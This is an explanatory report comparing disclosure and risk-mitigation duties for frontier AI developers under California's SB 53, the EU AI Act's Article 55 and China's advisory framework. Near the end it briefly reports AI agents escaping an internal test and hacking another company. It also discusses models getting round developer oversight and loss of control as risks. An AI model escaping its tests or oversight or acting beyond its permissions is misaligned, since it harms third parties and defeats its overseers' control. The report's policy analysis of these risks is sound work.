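# Disclosure Duties and Risk-Mitigation Duties for Developers of Frontier AI

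## Three kinds of duty and the three regimes that use them

Disclosure duties and risk-mitigation duties are two kinds of legal obligation that governments place on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A disclosure duty requires a developer to share information, for instance by publishing a safety plan or reporting an accident to an agency. A risk-mitigation duty, or substantive duty, requires the developer to address the danger itself, for instance by testing a model or guarding it against theft. Governments can also use advisory measures, which recommend such steps in an official document but carry no penalty.

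The dangers in question are rare and very large. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a law known as SB 53, mentions AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over AI systems, and deals with them mainly through disclosure. The European Union relies mainly on substantive duties, set out in the EU AI Act's *Article 55*. China's AI Safety Governance Framework is advisory.

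### Telling, acting and advising

Food law has examples of all three. A soup maker has a disclosure duty to print the salt content on the tin, but the law does not limit how much salt it uses. A dairy has a substantive duty to make its milk safe before selling it. A health ministry's leaflet on how long to keep leftovers is advice, and there is no fine for ignoring it.

Disclosure duties are harder to classify. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) argues that the classification depends on what the rule is for. Disclosure is the goal itself if legislators want an informed public, but it is a rudimentary way of regulating how a firm manages risk if they want managers to behave differently after having to gather and face the facts. SB 53 seems to have both aims. Its findings refer to public trust and accountability, and also state that safety will depend in part on developers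 "taking due care".

It is more practical to compare laws by what a developer must do to comply. A duty is a disclosure duty if the developer can meet it by publishing or reporting information, however alarming that information is.

### Technique, outcome and process

Coglianese and Lazer sort substantive duties by whether the rule intervenes when a firm plans, when it acts, or when its work produces results.

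A rule can prescribe a technique. Many countries require dairies to heat milk to a set temperature for a set time, commonly 72 °C for 15 seconds. An inspector can check this easily, but a dairy that finds a cheaper and safer method gets no credit for it, and the rule may work poorly for some plants.

A rule can instead set an outcome, such as a maximum number of bacteria in the finished product, and let the dairy choose its method. This works only if somebody can measure the outcome at a reasonable cost.

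The remaining kind of duty is a process duty, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation. The firm must run a risk-management process, but it chooses the details. Their main example is the system that the US Department of Agriculture imposed on meat and poultry plants in 1996. Inspectors had traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, which does not reveal microbes. Under the newer rules, a plant lists what could go wrong at each stage of its production line. It picks out the points where it can control a hazard, sets a limit for each, decides how often to check, writes down what it will do when a reading exceeds the limit, and keeps records. The plant does not need government approval for the plan beforehand, but inspectors can read the plan and the records, and can find the plant in violation if the plan is inadequate.

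Coglianese and Lazer think process duties make most sense where the regulator can neither measure the outcome cheaply nor name a technique that suits every firm for long. Frontier AI fits that description fairly well, because nobody can count the catastrophes that a safeguard prevented, and methods for building and testing models change quickly. But Coglianese and Lazer call the benefits potential. A process duty achieves little if firms plan half-heartedly or don't carry out their plans.

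Some laws require a firm to write a plan but not to follow it. In Massachusetts, for example, heavy users of toxic chemicals must analyse how they use them and write a plan for using less. A state-authorised planner must certify the plan, but the public cannot read it. Whether a law also requires the firm to follow its plan matters a lot for SB 53.

### The three instruments

The EU AI Act is a regulation of the European Parliament and the Council, so it binds companies in every member state without national legislation. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first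 formal requests to companies on 24 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The statute sets no start date for its duties, so they took effect on 1 January 2026 under the state's default rule. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for its civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The law overrides newer city and county rules on the same subject, but does not apply where federal law preempts it.

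China's framework comes from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, which published the first version in September 2024 and a second in September 2025. The framework is not binding, so it has no legal date of application. China's binding rules on generative AI services are in separate instruments.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the EU's AI law and has been in force since 27 July 2026. Most of the attention went to its delays to the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use in hiring. These rules were due in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The Omnibus did not change Articles 51 to 55, so developers of frontier models got no delay, new threshold or lighter duties.

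The Omnibus did make minor changes related to the Article 55 duties. Companies may use the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU document, to show that they comply with Article 55. Before the Omnibus, the Commission could approve such a code through a formal legal act. Now it publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate, and the recitals state that following a code creates no presumption of compliance. Article 55 still refers to an "approved" code, which is a small inconsistency. The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, so one authority now oversees a developer's model and most of the products the developer builds on it.

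### Both laws mix the kinds

One of the four duties in Article 55 is a disclosure duty, which requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The other three are substantive, though they differ in how specific they are.

Providers must evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). This comes close to prescribing a technique, but the article names no protocol. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, which is a process duty because the article doesn't set a level at which a risk becomes too high. They must ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on, which is a very loose outcome rule. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*,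 every provider of a general-purpose model must also draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

SB 53, by contrast, mostly concerns information. Developers publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES). Large developers also send OES regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. The important exception is the risk framework, a company's written plan for finding, judging and reducing severe risks. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish one, and breaking it exposes the company to the civil penalty.

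So SB 53 contains a process duty that goes further than the Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, since the company must publish its framework and follow it. But the statute sets no minimum standard for what the framework must achieve. It lists ten subjects, including safeguards, cybersecurity and outside assessment, and requires the framework to describe how the company "approaches" each. A company can therefore comply by writing down modest commitments and meeting them. The law also forbids developers to retaliate against employees who raise certain safety concerns, which is a duty about conduct that doesn't fit neatly under either label.

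The label "advisory" describes legal force, whereas the other two labels describe the content of a duty. China's framework illustrates this, since much of what it recommends would be a substantive duty if a law required it.

### Who is covered

Both binding laws identify frontier models mainly by training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. This number is a rough measure of capability, but a developer can estimate it before training starts.

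| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | China's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations | No threshold |
| Revenue | No test | More than $500 million in the previous year, for the heavier duties | No test |
| Other ways in | The Commission can designate a model | None | Addresses AI developers, service providers and users in general |
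| Lighter tier | Other general-purpose models; the Commission's guideline is more than 10^23 operations and the ability to generate language | Developers above 10^26 operations with lower revenue | None |

The EU threshold creates a presumption that a provider can try to rebut. It is a tenth of California's threshold.

A hypothetical developer in Paris has $2 billion in yearly revenue and customers in both Europe and California. Its newest model has 400 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so training took about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. That is more than three times the EU threshold, so Article 55 applies. But it is only about a third of California's threshold, so the company is not a frontier developer under SB 53,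 regardless of its revenue.

Suppose the company then uses another 7 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. SB 53 counts those operations too, which brings the total to 1.06 × 10^26, and the company must now publish a risk framework and meet the related duties. If its revenue were $300 million, it would only have to publish a basic transparency report, report incidents, be honest in its public statements about catastrophic risk, and protect whistleblowers. It would not face the statute's civil penalty, which applies only to large frontier developers.

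Firms that only adapt another developer's model mostly fall outside both laws. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that they become providers only in exceptional cases. Whether California's law applies depends on the computing power that the firm itself has used or intends to use.

Fixed thresholds soon become outdated in this field. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the figure. The Commission has described the threshold as under review, but the version in force on 27 July, reproduced in its *Article 51*, still had 10^25. If the number doesn't change, Article 55 will cover more and more models that are well behind the frontier.

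The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, provided neither the Parliament nor the Council objects. California's process is slower. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature each year whether to update the definitions.

### Systemic risk and catastrophic risk

The threshold determines which developers have duties. Each law separately defines the risks those duties cover, called "systemic risk" in the EU and "catastrophic risk" in California. The legal definitions are more detailed than the European Commission's explanation, which describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from models with an equivalent impact.

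| | Systemic risk (EU) | Catastrophic risk (California) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | A significant impact on the EU market; no figure | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
| Kind of harm | Public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or society as a whole | Death, serious injury, or damage to or loss of property |
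| How it arises | From capabilities specific to the most advanced models, in a way that can spread at scale | The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escapes the control of its developer or user |
| Express exclusions | None in the definition | Information already available elsewhere in similar form; lawful federal activity; harm to which the model did not materially contribute; falls in share prices |

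California's definition is much the more precise, and the precision leaves a lot out. A model that helps somebody manipulate a national election creates no catastrophic risk unless people die or property suffers on the required scale. Harm that builds up gradually is also a poor fit. Ten thousand unconnected frauds of $200,000 each add up to $2 billion, but no single incident comes near the threshold. (A court might see one coordinated campaign as a single incident; the statute does not define the term.)

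The gap on cyberattacks is more surprising. The clause covers attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang supervises a model step by step while it disables a power grid, the clause does not seem to apply, even if the attack causes several billion dollars in damage. The clause on loss of control would not apply either, because the model is doing what its users want.

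The EU definition could cover all of these cases, but the risk must be specific to what the EU AI Act calls high-impact capabilities, those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models on record. The definition therefore excludes harm that an ordinary older model could cause just as well. It also appears to exclude a disaster abroad that has no significant effect on the EU market. Because "the most advanced" changes every few months, a risk that counts as systemic today may stop counting once weaker models can pose it too, even though the danger to the public has hardly shrunk.

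The wider definition also gives developers less guidance. A company in California can leave a risk out of its framework if the scenario could not kill or seriously injure more than 50 people and would cause little property damage. Article 55 has no such cut-off, so a provider must decide for itself how large a harm has to be before it is systemic. The Code of Practice is its main guide, but the AI Office can disagree with its decision.

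## How each kind of duty is supposed to reduce risk

Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that it gives a biology student real help with making a dangerous virus. A disclosure duty requires the company to publish a summary of that finding, but publishing it doesn't change the model. Disclosure reduces the risk only if someone who can reward or punish the company reads and understands the summary, and the company then decides that adding a safeguard is better than facing the reaction. A risk-mitigation duty is more direct because the law itself requires the company to deal with the problem.

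### Who reads a disclosure

A company that never tests whether its model can help people work with viruses has no finding to disclose, and companies that do test may keep the results to themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) cites an index that scored 14 large AI developers on openness in 2024. The average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about what the companies did to reduce them. A legal duty to disclose is meant to raise these scores. It may also reduce risk before publication, since a manager who knows that a bad result will become public has a reason to fix the problem first.

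The effect of a published plan depends largely on who reads it. Employees are the best-informed readers because they can compare the plan with what happens at work. They can complain internally, go to the authorities or quit, but they need protection from dismissal. SB 53 gives them some protection, though *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group who qualify.

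Customers can switch to a rival model if they have comparable facts about each one. That makes switching a good check on faults that hurt customers, such as a model leaking their files, but a poor one on catastrophic risk. A law firm that drafts contracts with a model loses nothing when the same model helps a stranger make a virus, so it has little reason to switch. Drivers can reduce their own risk by wearing a seat belt, but as Bommasani and colleagues point out, nobody can opt out of AI's effects on a whole society.

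Investors can sell their shares or press for a change of policy. To decide whether to do either, they need an estimate of what a disaster would cost the company, and nobody has a good one. Even a good estimate would leave out most of the harm to other people.

Courts can award damages, but they need a plaintiff, evidence and usually an injury that has already happened. Disclosure helps provide the evidence, since a plaintiff can quote a company's own risk assessment against it. Bommasani and colleagues expect disclosure to favour careful developers, who could point to a public, independently checked record, and to expose developers with suspect practices.

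Legislators can pass a stricter law, but they need evidence that covers several companies and arrives early enough to act on. Journalists and academics can't punish a developer directly, but they can turn a 200-page technical document into something a legislator or customer will use. Bommasani and colleagues often prefer publication to confidential reports because, they say, such outsiders are often the first to notice harm from a technology. SB 53 only partly follows this advice. The summaries of risk from internal use go to OES, so most of these readers never see them.

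### A standard, a regulator and a sanction

A risk-mitigation duty can work even if the public never reads what a company discloses. It needs a standard that separates acceptable from unacceptable conduct, a regulator who can judge whether the company met that standard, and a penalty larger than what the company gains by violating it.

California nearly enacted such a law for frontier AI. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047), written by state senator Scott Wiener, passed both houses of the California Legislature in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million.

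SB 1047 set a standard of reasonable care. A developer could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, roughly meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or comparably grave harm. Before training began, the developer also had to secure the model against theft and misuse, write a safety plan, and be able to shut the model down completely.

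"Unreasonable" is a vague word, so the bill listed things for a court to consider. One was whether the company's safety plan was better or worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models. This comparison lets the standard change as the industry learns, but if every developer is careless, carelessness starts to look reasonable. The bill called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive", so a court could still have found that the whole industry fell short.

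The bill relied mainly on auditors to judge compliance. From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and show it unredacted documents. A new nine-member state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have approved regulations on which models the law covered. The Attorney General could have asked a court to order a developer to stop. If a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could also have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a repeat. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company subject to them.

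A risk-mitigation duty can fail if its standard is too loose, because lawyers can defend almost anything under a term like "adequate" cybersecurity in Article 55 of the EU AI Act. It can also fail if the regulator has no technical staff who can tell a serious test from a weak one. The regulator needs information too, because it can't judge conduct it never hears about. SB 1047 therefore included disclosure duties, such as publishing redacted versions of the safety plan and the audit report.

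### The veto and what SB 53 kept

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected more to its scope than to the duties it imposed. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading that could keep pace with it.

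Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 does not argue against audits or shutdown switches. It calls for "proactive guardrails" and says that California cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe. Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and so also misses small, dangerous models. If that threshold creates false security, it does so in both bills. The more important difference between them is how much they require of the companies they cover.

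| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Required and published; had to satisfy a duty of reasonable care | Required and published; the company chooses how much to promise |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Full shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
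| Incident reports | To the Attorney General within 72 hours | To OES within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, in narrower form |

California nearly brought back an audit requirement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the July 2025 draft, proposed yearly audits starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The law that Newsom signed does not require them. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

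### The case for starting with disclosure

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they wrote the California Report. It discusses the "evidence dilemma", a term from an earlier international report on AI safety. A government that requires safeguards now, with little evidence, may require useless or unnecessary ones, but if it waits for better evidence, models' capabilities may jump suddenly and make it too late to prevent the harm. In mid-2025 some experts thought that AI-enabled biological attacks or loss of control were decades away, while others thought that harm on that scale could come within months.

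Disclosure is attractive here because it is fairly cheap and produces the missing evidence. Bommasani and colleagues could already cite examples from documents that companies had published voluntarily. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Much of the public evidence that the risks were growing came from the firms themselves, so a state that wants to regulate sensibly has good reason to ensure that they keep publishing such documents.

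Under the California Report's "trust but verify" approach, the state trusts developers to know their own models and report on them, and lets others check the claims. The checking is essential because, as Bommasani and colleagues write, transparency alone is insufficient. They cite tobacco companies that publicly cast doubt on dangers their own research had confirmed, and they ask for independent assessment and protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. They endorsed no particular bill. SB 53 drew on their work, but it adopted much more of the reliance on developers' own reports than of the outside checking.

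Another argument concerns competition. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener, presents SB 53 as turning the industry's voluntary promises into law. A company that spends money on testing is then at less of a disadvantage against a rival that quietly stops. This argument works for the duty to have a plan and follow it, but less well for what the plan contains, since the rival can still publish a less thorough one.

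The fullest recent defence is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence for later policy. In its account, companies hold much of the expertise, so they design the safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check. The lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California Report, so the defence comes from some of the people who devised the approach. But the report also says that SB 53 should not be "the final chapter", and that California still needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and fuller reporting of serious incidents.

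The two sides disagree about whether anyone can verify what companies claim. Ziosi and colleagues write that the approach empowers government bodies to do so. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a memo from an advocacy group, objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check these claims, and that enforcement will depend on press reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's suspicions. Both descriptions can be true, because the Attorney General may sue a large developer that breaks its plan, but no auditor has to check whether the developer is following it.

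### The case for requiring mitigation

The ARI memo's strongest complaint is that when a company finds something alarming, SB 53 does not require it to reduce the risk beyond what its own framework promises. The company can also drop a promise by publishing a new version of the framework, so it still decides how much to reduce the risk, even though it profits from a quick release.

Suppose a company worth $50 billion is about to release a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion in harm. A safeguard would remove the danger, but the delay would cost $200 million.

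- The expected harm to everybody is $500 billion ÷ 1,000 = $500 million, so the safeguard is well worth its price.
- The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $50 billion ÷ 1,000 = $50 million. From its point of view the safeguard is a waste of $150 million.

The people who run the company don't have to be wicked or badly informed for this to go wrong. They could publish every one of these figures and still release the model. Disclosure changes the decision only if customers, investors, courts and the rest together add more than $150 million to the expected cost of going ahead. A ban on releasing the model without the safeguard would settle the matter directly, provided a regulator could find out that the danger was there. (Real companies have other motives, of course, and the probability in such a calculation is never known this well.)

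The other main argument is that readers of disclosures usually learn which companies to distrust by seeing things go wrong. Diners, for example, avoid a restaurant after newspapers report that it poisoned customers. Bommasani and colleagues say that building codes reached their present balance through "significant trial and error". An engineered pandemic would leave little opportunity to learn this way, and a fine afterwards would repair very little of the harm. Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, made this point in a statement that Senator Scott Wiener released after the 2024 veto. Calvin called the veto a "dangerous gamble" because catastrophic threats may materialise quickly.

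The best argument for disclosure duties is that people can learn from near misses. Airlines, for instance, can discover that two runways are confusingly marked without having a crash. AI companies can learn this way too, but only if they notice their near misses and have to report them, and only if the near misses happen before a serious accident.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* tries to measure what SB 53 lacks by rating it against ten principles from the school's own framework, on a four-level scale that starts at 0. SB 53 gets no score above 2. It gets 1 for safety, because it bans no release, and 1 for accountability, because it requires no independent audit. Even for transparency it gets only 2, because it requires a lot of disclosure but doesn't check that readers understand it. The analysis says that SB 1047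 would have scored higher on several principles.

The scores need some caution because a low score measures distance from the Stanford framework, which isn't the same as danger left unaddressed. SB 53 gets zero for data stewardship, which covers matters such as where training data comes from and who owns it, but the law was never about that, and California regulates disclosure of training data separately. The analysis also describes SB 53 as mere disclosure of intentions, which is a little unfair because the law makes large developers comply with their own plans. The comment about readers is more useful, since it identifies a weakness that a longer report would not fix.

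### Rules that age, box-ticking and regulators who know less

Opponents of mandated safeguards say that the rules will be out of date almost as soon as they are written. Albergotti (2026), in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, makes this objection to a California measure on independent organisations that would test frontier models before release. The objection is persuasive against rules that specify a technique. For example, a 2023 law that prescribed particular tests for chatbots would have been of little use for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

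The objection that risk-mitigation rules become outdated applies less to a duty of reasonable care, whose meaning shifts with industry practice, or to a law that lets an agency update the details. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to revise its computing thresholds every year from 2027. ARI wants any federal law to give an agency similar powers, because Congress can take years to amend a statute. Disclosure laws become outdated too. Only new legislation can change SB 53's definitions or its list of reportable incidents.

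The objection that risk-mitigation duties encourage box-ticking is harder to answer. A company may do what the checklist requires and stop thinking about the danger, and a more detailed checklist makes this more tempting. SB 1047 would have required a detailed plan, a yearly review, an audit report, and a statement of compliance signed by a senior executive. But disclosure duties have the same problem, and probably a worse one, because most of what they require is documents. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, which is broadly sympathetic to SB 53, leaves open whether the law's transparency reports will contain meaningful information or "drift toward boilerplate".

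Auditors can help by checking what a company does as well as what it writes. Under SB 1047, however, developers would have chosen and paid their own auditors, giving auditors who wanted to be rehired a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill would have fined auditors who knowingly misreported, but it is hard to say whether that would have been enough.

Regulators may also lack the knowledge to choose good safeguards, because developers know more about their models than any official does. This is a large part of why Ziosi and colleagues would let companies design the safeguards. A regulator that picks the wrong safeguard can make companies misdirect their effort. Worse, for some dangers nobody yet knows what safeguard would work, and requiring one by law won't produce that knowledge.

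Supporters of mandates can reply that a regulator doesn't need to know how to build a safe model. The law can require the developer to show that its safeguards are good enough, and the regulator then has to judge that argument, which is easier than making it. Judging it is still demanding, which is why SB 1047 reserved seats on its board for specialists in AI safety, weapons and cybersecurity. SB 53 also needs expert readers, because somebody at OES or in the Attorney General's office has to recognise when a summary leaves out something important.

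Such people are scarce, as the Carnegie report's author list illustrates. One contributor has since joined OES. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the California Report, is now at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

### The argument after summer 2026

The dispute changed in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped an internal test and hacked another company, Hugging Face, and state officials said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) asked people on both sides of the 2024 fight what they now thought. Wiener, who wrote both bills, said the critics who had called the dangers science fiction were wrong. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI bill, called the veto a mistake. A former OpenAI employee estimated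 that SB 1047 would have put state AI policy about two years ahead. Calvin, now at the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that California could have begun setting up mandatory audits and requiring measures against loss of control.

Wiener also believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and the bill's text partly supports him. The ban on dangerous releases would not have helped, because it did not apply to using a model solely for training or reasonable evaluation. The duties on security and reasonable care, which began before training, would have applied. So would the duty to report within 72 hours, if the incident "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm. But that is a disclosure duty, so part of what Wiener regrets losing is a wider and faster version of what SB 53 already does, and California could enact it without adopting any safety standards. Nobody can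 know whether audits would have prevented the breach, and a developer would have undergone at most one by then.

Opponents of SB 1047 have mostly not changed their minds. Newsom's office answered that the governor had signed SB 53, which it said was designed to be updated as threats evolve. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the eight members of Congress who had written against SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not regret it. Khanna wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning instead, so he objects to a state doing the regulating and seems not to object to substantive duties themselves.

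OpenAI's leadership had opposed SB 1047, but in August the company called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The Attorney General was already investigating OpenAI by then, which is a reason not to read too much into the request. In October, members of a legislative committee questioned AI executives and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*).

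## What developers must put in their risk plans

AI companies were writing risk frameworks before any law required them. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the major American developers promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would set risk thresholds for their models and tie particular safeguards to each threshold. SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both build on these frameworks, and the Code also asks developers to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

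### Ten subjects and no minimum

The California Legislature listed the ten subjects that a framework must cover:

1. How it builds national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices into the framework.
2. How it defines the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it checks whether a model has reached them.
3. How it applies safeguards, given the results of those checks.
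4. How it reviews the checks and the safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company.
5. How it uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.
6. How it updates the framework, including what triggers an update and when a modified model has changed enough to need a new transparency report.
7. How it protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering, by insiders as well as outsiders.
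8. How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.
9. How its internal governance ensures that all this happens.
10. How it handles catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight.

The requirements are mostly a list of topics that a framework must cover. A developer must set a threshold but can choose where to set it. The Attorney General can sue if a framework omits internal use, because the company has failed to publish a compliant document, but a framework that covers internal use in two weak sentences probably doesn't violate the law.

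A company can address the fifth subject while committing to very little. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company names as its framework under SB 53, states that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". OpenAI could consult nobody and still comply with that statement.

The developer must post the framework "clearly and conspicuously" on its website. It can redact passages when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to send this text to the state, so the Attorney General would presumably have to ask for it during an investigation.

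The developer must also review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's approval for the change.

The statute gives a company 30 days to publish a change to its framework but doesn't specify which version binds the company in the meantime. Suppose a company drops a promised test from its framework on 1 March, releases a model without the test on 5 March, and publishes the change on 31 March. The Attorney General could argue that the old version applied on 5 March because it was the one the public could read, and the company could argue that the new version applied because the company had already adopted it.

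### How a statement becomes an enforceable promise

A promise on a company's website is usually hard to enforce. The company has no contract with the public at large, and laws against deceptive advertising mostly help people who bought something because of the deception, so they offer little to others who might die in an engineered pandemic.

SB 53 avoids this problem by making it a violation for a large developer to fail to comply with its own framework. The Attorney General has to prove what the company committed to in the framework and that it did something else, but does not have to prove that anyone was hurt or that the missing safeguard would have made a difference.

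Suppose a company's framework promises two weeks of outside testing for every new model, but a launch is running late and the company gives the testers three days. The company has violated SB 53 even if no one is harmed, whereas a negligence claim would require an injury. If the framework had promised "appropriate" outside testing, the company could argue that three days was appropriate for this model, and it might well win.

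No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer must also be truthful about whether it is following its framework. The ban on false statements covers more than the framework and other official documents, so it should also apply to interviews, blog posts and testimony to legislators. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

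The ban is reinforced by the transparency report that a large developer must publish with each new model, which must summarise the company's risk assessments and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. A company that skipped a promised test can either admit the omission in the report, which gives the Attorney General the evidence, or give a misleading account and commit a second violation. Vague promises are again safer for the company, since it is very hard to prove that a company doesn't "take safety seriously".

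### The Code of Practice, step by step

Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first companies to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign at all.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Article 55. It has to devise another adequate means of compliance and demonstrate it to the Commission. Signatories can use the method set out in the Code, and the Commission has said that it will focus on whether they follow it. The Commission can also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. However, the AI Omnibus made clear that the Code is not a safe harbour.

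A signatory writes what the Code calls a safety and security framework, and then identifies the systemic risks of each model. It must always include four: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also consider whether the model poses others. It then analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how the harm could come about, and estimating its likelihood and severity.

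The company compares the results with its risk tiers, which are levels of danger defined mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not have reached at least one of them. Otherwise a company could have a model at the top of its scale and no plan for the next model. Finally, the company decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable, with a safety margin for error. If it isn't, the company should not continue developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk.

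OpenAI uses one public document for both California and the Code, so it offers a real example of tiers. For chemical and biological weapons it has three:

- In tier 1, the model adds little to what a search engine offers, or gives minor help to people who are already experts.
- In tier 2, it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.
- In tier 3, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of engineering a biological threat without human intervention.

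Suppose a new model does well on questions about fixing failed virology experiments. That doesn't prove it has reached tier 2, since a novice also needs equipment and practical skill. But OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, and it treats a good test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. So it would probably put this model in tier 2 and look at the safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. It would release the model if it judged the remaining risk acceptable, and document why.

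The document is much less definite about that last judgement and gives no figure or test for how much remaining risk is too much. It also has no tiers for manipulation, though the Code calls for them for all four compulsory risks. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The document is only the public summary of OpenAI's EU framework, and the full version may contain more.

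### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In some industries the regulator sets the acceptable level of risk. Aviation authorities, for instance, expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per hour of flight, and manufacturers design to that figure. Neither SB 53 nor Article 55 sets a similar limit for AI, partly because nobody knows how to estimate such a probability for a model.

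In California the developer decides, and it doesn't even have to define an acceptable level of risk.

In the EU the developer also decides first, but it must justify its decision to the AI Office, which receives both the framework and a report on each model and can disagree. Article 55 requires the developer to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and following its own tiers doesn't necessarily meet that duty if it made them too generous.

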